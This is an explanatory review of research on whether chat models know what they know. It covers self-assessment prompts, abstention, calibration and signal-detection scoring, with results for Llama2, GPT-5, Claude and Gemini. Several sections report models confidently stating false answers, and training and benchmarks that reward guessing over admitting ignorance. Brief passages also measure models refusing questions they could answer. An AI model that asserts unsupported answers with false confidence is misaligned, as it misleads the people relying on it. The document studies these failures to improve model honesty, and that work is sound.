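# Asking chat models what they know: stated confidence, "I don't know" examples, and self-assessment before and after answering

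## What it means for a model to know an answer, and four ways to ask it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies in ordinary language to written questions and requests. Unless it has a search tool, it answers factual questions from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of its answers are wrong, and these tend to read just like the right ones. One easy remedy is to ask the model whether it knows the answer, whether it is sure of the answer it gave, how sure it is, or whether "I don't know" would be the better reply. Researchers have studied such questions since about 2022, but their results are hard to interpret without some idea of what it could mean for a program like this to know anything.

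### Why a chat model answers anyway

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable replies. A further stage trains it to favour replies that human raters prefer.

Pretraining text comes without labels marking statements as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, and this is enough for it to learn spelling, which follows patterns. Pets' birthdays follow no pattern, but the model can still produce a fluent date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on such errors that holds even if the training text is error-free. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear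 exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

The later training stages could teach the model to decline, but they often discourage this. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) argues that instruction tuning also rewards the model for producing the text supplied, which does little to train it to say it doesn't know. Raters often like confident, fluent answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a plausible invention can therefore earn more reward than "I don't know".

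Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a model that declines has none. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of answers right compared with 22%. But o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

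Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably prevent wrong answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, "if you know". It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

The best models have since become much more likely to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, looks at the questions a model failed to get right and reports the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In November 2025, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October 2026, is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the next two models are at 11% and 14%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but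 a fall this large is probably due more to changes in the models than to changes in the questions. The highest accuracy on the new version is 68%, so even the most accurate model failed to get 32% of the questions right.

### The knowledge boundary and the four cases

Each model has its own knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer correctly from what it learned in training and the questions it cannot.

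The definition looks simple until one asks how many wordings of a question the model has to get right. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two answers. Let k be a piece of knowledge, let Q be the set of all question-answer pairs (q, a) that express it, and let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The fact lies within the *parametric* boundary if P(a | q) exceeds some threshold ε for at least one pair in Q. It lies within the *outward* boundary if P(a | q) exceeds ε for every pair that the researchers actually test. Suppose a model says "China" when someone asks which country has the panda as a national animal, but goes wrong when someone asks for a national animal of China. The fact is then inside the parametric boundary and, if the researchers tried both wordings, outside the outward one. (The survey also has a *universal*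 boundary, around everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer.)

Experimenters usually use a cruder definition. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, place a question within a model's knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly when it picks the most probable token at every step. They call this "a heuristic indicator", chosen because it is fast and reproducible. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define the boundary by the questions that a model can *confidently* answer. That definition is awkward here because it includes confidence, and the experiments are meant to test whether confidence goes with knowledge.

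It is better to keep the two apart. A model either can or cannot answer the panda question, and separately, what it writes about its own knowledge either fits that fact or does not. Chen, Liang and colleagues cross the two distinctions to get four cases:

| | The model can answer correctly | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **It recognises this** | Known known: it answers "China" | Known unknown: it says that it does not know |
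| **It does not recognise this** | Unknown known: it declines, or doubts a correct answer | Unknown unknown: it names some other country |

In each name, the first word refers to recognition and the second to knowledge. "Recognises" here means that the model's replies match what it can do, and does not imply inner experience.

Most of the worry concerns the unknown unknowns, where hallucinations (plausible but false statements) often occur. A model can avoid these by declining every question, but then it also refuses questions it could have answered. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same quadrants to models that take images as well as text, counts each refusal of a fact the model knows as an "alignment tax". A fair test has to cover both the questions a model can answer and the questions it can't.

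### Correctness as a stand-in for knowledge

To fill in that table, researchers need to know which column each question belongs in. They can't read a list of known facts out of a model, so they ask questions whose answers they already have and grade the replies. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. Nearly every result about self-assessment rests on some version of this rule, which is sensible but fails often enough to matter.

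A right answer can be a lucky guess or close to one. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may write "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts of this sort, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have plausibly memorised. Newer models have memorised far more, so the proportions will have changed, but the grading problem remains. If a model says that it does not know where Lindgren was born and then guesses right, the grader marks the "no" as a mistake, even though it was fair.

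Some wrong answers are more like false beliefs than gaps in knowledge, but the rule treats them all as gaps. A person who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will sincerely say that she knows the capital, and asking whether she is sure will not uncover the error. Chen, Liang and colleagues concede that their sorting of questions ignores erroneous beliefs. Models also make stable errors of this kind. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions that depend on words with a special local meaning, without supplying the meaning, and then checked whether the model's stated confidence was lower on the answers it got wrong. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.617, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Where the question gave a common word a new meaning, it was 0.463, no better than chance. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025)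 also documents wrong answers that models give with high certainty even though they have the correct fact.

That last finding points to a third problem, which is that a model can contain a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this, from tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it when shown the text that led up to it in the original article. It *knows* the fact only if it can answer four differently phrased questions about it, two in the direction of the text and two reversed. The threshold is a majority of correct answers over repeated attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking" (generating intermediate reasoning before answering) they failed to recall 25–33% of them. For example,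 a model may be able to answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at that club.

Smaller models show something similar. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The first token gives away part of the answer, but without that hint the models could also solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning, which suggests that the fact was already in the model.

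This is probably the most troublesome problem for self-assessment. If whether a model knows an answer depends on how the question is worded, "Do you know this?" may have no single true answer. A "yes" that looks overconfident for one wording may be correct for another.

Finally, some questions have no answer, because the information does not exist or because the question assumes something false. The model should decline to answer or correct the premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions. The model abstained on 30.9% of them and invented answers to the other 69.1%, although comparable small models invented answers far less often. It declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary answerable questions. Tests of "knowing what you don't know" often use unanswerable questions, but recognizing that a question is defective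 is arguably a different skill from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer, and a model could be good at the first but poor at the second.

### Four ways of asking

Chen, Liang and colleagues compared all four ways of asking on the same models. One of their example questions is which country has the panda as a national animal.

In *prior self-assessment*, the model judges only whether it can answer a question, before giving any answer. An example prompt is "Do you know which country has the panda as a national animal? Reply Yes or No."

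*Posterior self-assessment* asks the model, after it answers, to judge that particular answer: "You answered that the panda is a national animal of China. Are you sure? Reply Sure or Unsure." This is a different task from the first, because a model might reasonably reply "Yes" to the first prompt, name the wrong country, and then reject that country when the second prompt asks about it. Work on the posterior form goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022.

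With *verbalised confidence*, the user asks the model to state how confident it is in its answer: "Which country has the panda as a national animal? Give your answer and the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is correct." The model can use a phrase such as "fairly certain" instead of a number. Whoever reads the reply must then decide how much confidence is enough.

For *abstention*, the prompt asks the question and adds "If you don't know, write 'I don't know'", so the model makes no separate judgement. A stronger version puts in-context abstention examples before the question: a few sample questions with their answers, and a few answered "I don't know". Chen, Liang and colleagues used questions the model had already answered correctly and questions it had got wrong, replacing the wrong answers with "I don't know".

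The labels in the literature do not always match these definitions. *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "priori" and "posteriori" judgement, but its priori prompt tells the model to give a short answer if it can and to write "Unknown" if it cannot. Strictly speaking, this is abstention, because the model never judges the question separately from answering it. How often a model "gives up" under such a prompt may differ from how often it says "No" when simply asked whether it can answer.

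### How prompting differs from the other signals

Researchers can also estimate whether a model knows an answer without asking it whether it does. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. A probability of 0.98 for "China" is a better sign that the model knows the answer than 0.30, whatever confidence it states. For the 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, uncertainty over the answer's first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. *Sampling agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Ten replies of "China" are stronger evidence that it knows the answer than a mixture of China, Nepal and Japan. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

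Prompting is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A probe requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of graded examples to train on. Token probabilities require an interface that reveals them, and the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* calls methods that rely on them unsuitable for proprietary models. Sampling agreement needs only text, but the model has to answer the same question several times. Prompting works in an ordinary chat window and takes one or two replies, and the model can assess whether it knows the answer before generating a long one.

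The approaches can also be combined. Chen, de Melo and colleagues ask the model a yes-or-no question before it answers, as in prior self-assessment, but use the probability of "Yes" instead of the written reply. This gives a graded score rather than a binary one, though it again requires access to the model's internals.

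## How the replies are scored: separating known from unknown, and leaning to one reply

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and before each one a researcher asks whether it knows the answer. Its replies would be correct for 60 questions if it always said "Yes" and for 40 if it always said "No". Always saying "Yes" scores higher, but neither set of replies helps predict which questions the model will get wrong.

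A self-assessment score can mix two things. *Discrimination* is how much more readily the model claims to know an answer when it can give it than when it can't. *Response bias* is a tendency to favour one reply whatever the question. The difference matters when a score is low, because a different prompt or cut-off can often correct response bias but doesn't help much if the model replies the same way to known and unknown questions.

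### What a single percentage hides

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model either replies "Yes" when asked if it knows the answer and gets it right, or replies "No" and gets it wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) computed this score for three commercial models on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They asked about each question in two separate conversations, once to get the answer and once to ask whether the model knew it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.7%, GPT 5.2 scored 84.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.9%.

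But Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "Yes". The other two models would also have scored higher that way. The models' replies still carried information that this score doesn't capture. Working back from the rates Park and colleagues report, Gemini said "Yes" to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. Claude said "Yes" to about 84% and 53%, respectively. Claude's replies therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's, although Claude has the lowest score of the three.

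One fix is to use *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on the known questions and its accuracy on the unknown ones. A model that always gives the same reply then gets 50%, however easy the questions are. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which reply a model leans toward. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models call an external tool when they should. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

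### Four prompts on the same questions

Chen and colleagues also used a form of balanced accuracy to compare the four ways of asking. Their comparison is now old, since they first posted it in June 2024 and tested the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Llama2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023.

The questions came from three datasets, 2,000 from each: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine) and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works. Each model first answered every question without being offered the option to decline. The 7B model got 45.2% right on TriviaQA, 16.6% on Natural Questions and 21.7% on PopQA. The 13B model got 52.0%, 21.9% and 23.5%. The questions each model got right formed its known set, T_k, and the rest formed its unknown set, T_unk.

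The prior prompt was "Do you know the answer to the following question honestly?", with an instruction to say only "Yes" or "No". The posterior prompt was "Are you sure that the answer to the following {Q} is the following {A}?", where {Q} is the question and {A} is the model's answer. The model had to say only "Sure" or "Unsure".

The prompt for verbalised confidence began "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct". It specified a scale from 0 to 1 and a guess as short as possible, with no other words. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the training set, and counted any probability below it as "I don't know".

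The prompt with in-context abstention examples instructed the model to follow some examples and added "When you do not know the answer, output Unknow" (misspelled in the original prompt). Four example questions followed. Three asked for the largest island in the Mediterranean, the host of the 2016 European football finals, and the film for which Audrey Hepburn won her only Oscar, and these had real answers. The fourth asked who leads the Catholic Church and was answered "Unknow". The prompt also instructed the model to output the most likely answer if there were several, which may have encouraged guessing.

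The study has three scores:

- K-aware is the share of T_k on which the model still gives the correct answer. A "Sure" about a correct answer counts, and so, it appears, does a "Yes".
- U-aware is the share of T_unk on which the model either expresses ignorance or gives a correct answer after all.
- S-aware = ½ (K-aware + U-aware).

A model that always claims to know the answer therefore scores 100 on K-aware, 0 on U-aware and 50 on S-aware. Both Llama models get these scores when the prompt doesn't invite them to decline. Each cell below gives K-aware / U-aware / S-aware, in per cent.

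| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prior | 96.3 / 7.5 / 51.9 | 65.4 / 31.8 / 48.6 | 97.0 / 10.3 / 53.6 |
| 7B, posterior | 70.5 / 57.9 / 64.2 | 31.6 / 82.8 / 57.2 | 62.7 / 55.6 / 59.1 |
| 7B, in-context examples | 86.4 / 25.8 / 56.1 | 42.3 / 85.3 / 63.8 | 53.6 / 65.1 / 59.3 |
| 7B, verbalised confidence | 14.3 / 95.8 / 55.1 | 17.6 / 97.3 / 57.4 | 17.5 / 95.0 / 56.3 |
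| 13B, prior | 88.6 / 14.2 / 51.4 | 38.2 / 81.8 / 60.0 | 81.3 / 26.5 / 53.9 |
| 13B, posterior | 100 / 0.3 / 50.0 | 100 / 0.1 / 50.0 | 100 / 0.0 / 50.0 |
| 13B, in-context examples | 99.7 / 1.5 / 50.6 | 90.8 / 25.1 / 58.0 | 96.8 / 6.7 / 51.7 |
| 13B, verbalised confidence | 60.0 / 68.9 / 64.4 | 50.8 / 81.8 / 66.3 | 44.7 / 89.8 / 67.3 |

Most of the S-aware scores are not far above 50, and similar scores can come from very different behaviour. On TriviaQA, the 7B model classified nearly every question as known under the prior prompt and hardly any under verbalised confidence, yet the two scores differ by only three points. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but under the posterior prompt it replied "Sure" to almost every question, including those it had got wrong.

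Which reply a model leans to also depends on the questions. With the same prior prompt, the 13B model mostly said "Yes" on TriviaQA and mostly "No" on PopQA. On PopQA, the 7B model said "Yes" slightly more often to questions it couldn't answer than to those it could, which is why its S-aware falls below 50.

In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues also measured how often the 7B model's replies agreed across the prior prompt, the posterior prompt and a plain request for the answer. Before any training, all three agreed on 53.4% of the TriviaQA questions, 45.6% of Natural Questions and 17.7% of PopQA. Each prompt's lean toward one reply is enough to explain most of this agreement. The untrained model always answers a plain request, so all three replies can agree only where it also says "Yes" and "Sure". If those two replies were related only through their link to correctness, the rates in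 the table would give agreement of about 52%, 43% and 14% (our own calculation). So the model's "Yes" before answering was only weakly related to its "Sure" afterwards, at least with these wordings.

The version that Chen and colleagues published in August 2025 replaces these figures with 35.2%, 22.2% and 39.3%, measured using prompts drawn from pools of four prior and four posterior wordings. PopQA went from the lowest agreement to the highest, so neither set of figures is a fixed property of the model.

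Apart from its age, the study's main weakness is that it tests only two sizes of one model family and uses a single wording for each row of the table. It also covers only short factual answers and grades them by exact match with a reference, which can put a question the model knows in the unknown set.

Such grading errors can change conclusions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that his automatic scorer had rejected 53% of one model's answers that human judges accepted, and 26% of another's, mostly because the correct name was inside a longer sentence. In earlier versions of the paper, he had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After he corrected the scorer, that pattern weakened on one dataset and vanished on the other. Chen and colleagues asked for short phrases, which should reduce the problem in their study but probably not eliminate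 it.

### Separating power and lean as two numbers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, uses one number for how well the replies separate known from unknown questions and another for how far they lean to one reply. It assumes that every question gives the observer some amount of evidence that it knows the answer. Known questions give more evidence on average than unknown ones, but the two groups overlap. The observer says "Yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*.

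Let H, the hit rate, be the share of known questions to which the model says "Yes", and let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of unknown questions to which it says "Yes". Then, in the standard form that Dong and colleagues give:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and is 0 if the replies don't separate them. Park and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as low, around 1.0 as moderate, and 2.5 or more as near-perfect. The criterion, c, is 0 if the replies don't lean either way, negative if they lean towards claiming knowledge, and positive if they lean towards denying it.

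Chen and colleagues don't report d′ or c, so we calculated the approximate values below from their TriviaQA percentages for the 7B model, using K-aware as H and 100 minus U-aware as F. In the last row, an answer counts as known if its least probable token is probable enough, with no self-assessment involved.

| Signal | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 96.3% | 92.5% | 0.35 | −1.61 |
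| Posterior | 70.5% | 42.1% | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| In-context examples | 86.4% | 74.2% | 0.45 | −0.87 |
| Verbalised confidence | 14.3% | 4.2% | 0.66 | +1.40 |
| Lowest token probability | 61.8% | 13.8% | 1.39 | +0.39 |

The posterior and verbalised prompts differ mainly in how far they lean to one reply. Their values of d′ are close, and with about 900 known and 1,100 unknown questions, each value has a standard error between 0.06 and 0.10, so the data don't show that one prompt separated the questions better than the other. The posterior prompt has an S-aware of 64.2 and verbalised confidence has 55.1, but with the same d′ and no lean, verbalised confidence would have had about 63.

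Chen and colleagues had already tuned the cut-off, so it is not obvious how to remove that lean. One plausible explanation is that the model wrote only a few different probabilities. If, say, most answers get 0.8 or 0.9 and a few get 1.0, a cut-off can accept either just those few or nearly all the answers. The c of +1.40 therefore reflects both the model and its cut-off, and doesn't show that the model was cautious by nature.

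These numbers are also rough because U-aware counts some correct answers along with expressions of ignorance. This doesn't affect the posterior prompt's result, since the published breakdown shows that all of the 57.9% were expressions of doubt. With in-context examples, however, the model answers the questions again. It may now get right a question it first got wrong, which raises U-aware, or get wrong a question it first got right, which lowers K-aware even though it didn't decline to answer. Verbalised confidence may have the same problem, since the model also makes a new guess there.

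The calculation fails for the 13B model under the posterior prompt because H is 100% and z(100%) is infinite. Statistical corrections exist, but the result here would depend on about three "Unsure" replies among 960 unknown questions. A score of 100/0.3 shows an extreme lean but almost nothing about separating power. The model may have had useful information about its errors that its replies didn't reflect.

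The 7B model's 0.35 under the prior prompt is the figure most comparable with newer results. Park and colleagues, who also used TriviaQA and asked about knowledge separately from the answer, report 0.94 for GPT 5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. The wording and grading differ, but an improvement this large is probably real. All three models are still at or below the level the paper calls moderate.

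### Whether the lean really moves on its own

Splitting a score into d′ and c is worthwhile only if the two can change separately. In the textbook case, an observer who is told that false alarms have serious consequences will move the threshold but see no better or worse than before. Language models come fairly close to this. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested them on two-choice judgements and found that reversing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. Adding a sentence about how common one of the answers was moved c by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. The changes in d′ went in no consistent direction but were too large to ignore, so the paper compares models only on identical prompts. It concludes that c depends on both the model and the prompt.

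Abstention shows a similar pattern. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a *Refusal Index* that is meant to ignore how often a model refuses. For each question i, let r_i be the probability that the model refuses and w_i the probability that it would answer wrongly. The index is the rank correlation between the two:

Refusal Index = corr(rank(r_i), rank(w_i))

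The correlation is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no relation. A single run doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice. The model may refuse questions in the first run, but must answer those questions in the second. They then count how many questions fall into each combination of refused or not and right or wrong, and estimate the correlation that best fits these counts, assuming they come from two correlated variables that each follow a bell curve.

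The Refusal Index was tested for stability on SimpleQA by giving five open models four system prompts that urged different degrees of caution. The refusal rate varied by 39% of its average (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A widely used combined score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, varied by 22%. The Refusal Index varied by only 9%, although the figure for Gemma-3-12B was 23%. Telling a model to be careful mostly changed how often it refused, and had much less effect on whether it refused the right questions.

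### Scoring a stated confidence

When a model states its confidence, there is no single "Yes" to count, and researchers usually measure two properties. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches results. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, as before, is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who states 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. This person has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

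The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin, conf(b), with the share of right answers, acc(b). With n_b answers in bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) warn that the measure becomes unreliable when a model gives only two or three different confidence values, because most bins are then empty or nearly empty.

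AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to all of them leaves it unchanged. One-word replies such as "Yes" and "No" allow only two levels of confidence, so most pairs may be ties. AUROC then equals balanced accuracy, ½ (H + 1 − F), and is just as sensitive to a lean toward one reply.

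The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. If every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts, where ā is the overall share of right answers:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

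reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))²

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − ā)²

uncertainty = ā (1 − ā)

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution improves the score when a model sorts its answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right.

An invented example shows how these scores can differ. Three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A states 60% every time. Model B states 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then states 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. Model C gives the same answers as B, but states 99% where B states 90%, and 80% where B states 30%.

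| | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Model A has no calibration error because it states 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. But it also has no discrimination, since it gives all 100 answers the same confidence, and a user with time to check only 50 couldn't tell which to choose. Real models sometimes come close to this. Model C has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score, but a user who checked the 50 answers marked 80% would find 35 of the 40 mistakes. With some graded examples, the user could also learn to read "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 30%, which would make Model C equivalent to Model B. This wouldn't improve Model A's discrimination, because all its answers would still have the same confidence.

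The token probabilities of Llama2-Chat 7B behave somewhat like Model C. Chen and colleagues turned the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one confidence in two ways, by taking the lowest and by multiplying them together. On TriviaQA both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the lowest had an ECE of 0.26 and a Brier score of 0.24, while the product had an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.38. A model with 45.2% of its answers right could have got a Brier score of about 0.25 by stating 45.2% every time. Judged by Brier score alone, the product therefore looks worse than stating the same confidence every time, even though it ranks the answers well.

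These figures also allow a check on the d′ arithmetic. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, AUROC should equal the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. For the lowest token probability, the d′ values on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA predict AUROCs of about 0.84, 0.75 and 0.85, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.83, 0.77 and 0.85. The assumptions seem good enough for this signal, but they may not suit the four prompts.

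### Allowing for how hard the task is: meta-d′

AUROC has a drawback when researchers compare models or tasks. A model that does the task well tends to have more information with which to judge its own answers, so its confidence may separate right from wrong better simply because it is better at the task. *Meta-d′* is an attempt to allow for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in the task itself to produce the confidence ratings that the model gave. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives a ratio:

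M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means, loosely, that they use half of it.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with at least 10,000 trials for each. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so much of its variation reflected how well the models did the tasks. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing.

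For the questions in this field, though, meta-d′ is often the wrong tool, because it requires a task with two possible answers. "Which country has the panda as a national animal?" has no such pair, so there is no d′ for the task itself. Cacioli points out that researchers who force the method onto open questions end up computing both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio then comes out near 1 whatever the model does. He divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

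meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy (not the hit rate). The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative, and it doesn't assume bell curves. He used token probability as the confidence and found values from 0.15 to 0.30 for four open models on TriviaQA. AUROC put the four models in the same order, so the simpler measure would have worked just as well on his data.

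Papers name these measures inconsistently. Dai and Wang report a meta-d′ but calculate it as z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a fixed cut-off. Park and colleagues apply the same formula to "Yes" and "No" replies and call it type-2 d′. Neither calculation involves an ideal observer, so meta-d′ values from different papers may not be comparable.

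## Asking before the answer

In prior self-assessment, a model predicts whether it would answer a given question correctly. The prediction can be a "Yes" or "No", a percentage, or a decision to pass the question to someone else. It is easy to confuse with a judgement of whether the topic is familiar or whether the question is hard for people in general.

### What the model has to predict

In prior self-assessment, a model estimates the probability that it will answer a question correctly, having seen only the question. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each question as right or wrong from a single answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) samples 30 answers to each question and uses the share that are right, so a question's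 score can be a fraction such as two-thirds.

A model can be familiar with a topic and still be unable to answer a question about it. Chat models are trained on a great deal of text about Marie Curie, but probably none of them can name her dentist, so a model that judged by topic would wrongly say "Yes". Conversely, few people could give the fiftieth decimal of pi from memory, but a model may well have stored it, in which case "Yes" is correct.

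A small model may get 37 × 48 wrong if it has to reply at once, but right if it can first write 37 × 50 = 1850 and then subtract 74. "Can you answer this?" therefore has no definite answer until the tester specifies how the model may answer. The test also has to stop the model from working through the problem while it makes its prediction, or the model will be judging an answer it already has. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning because reasoning models could otherwise have solved the study's short coding tasks before making a prediction.

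A model can also answer correctly without the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". (A composite integer is the product of two smaller ones.) A model that picked integers at random would be right about 75% of the time, so 75% would be the correct prediction even for a model that had not learned what "composite" means.

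### Turning "Yes" into a score

To get a graded score from a yes-or-no prompt, researchers read off the probabilities that the reply is "yes" and that it is "no", and compute:

J(q) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Dividing by P(yes) + P(no) removes the probability the model gave to other first words, such as "I" or "Well". If P(yes) is 0.45 and P(no) is 0.15, J is 0.75. A lean towards "Yes" does not lower the AUROC of J, which depends only on the order of the scores.

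In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues tested this score on Phi-3-mini, a small open model from 2024. The AUROC was 0.649 on TriviaQA, 0.613 on science questions and 0.533 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K result is close to chance, which fits the multiplication example, since the wording of a problem may reveal little about whether a long calculation will go wrong.

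### P(IK), a trained predictor from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", in an early landmark paper on self-assessment before answering. P(IK) was not a reply to a prompt, but they also considered asking the model in words: "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies in steps of 10%. They hoped that examples in the prompt would make this approach work on new kinds of question, but set it aside after early experiments showed no major gains.

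Instead, they added a *value head*, an extra output that gives a single number, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model. If 20 of 30 sampled answers to a question were right, the training set included that question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". Without this training, the head was of little use, even with examples in the prompt.

The AUROCs below are for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. The four tasks in the last column are those in the first four rows, so GSM8K was new to the model in both cases.

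| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
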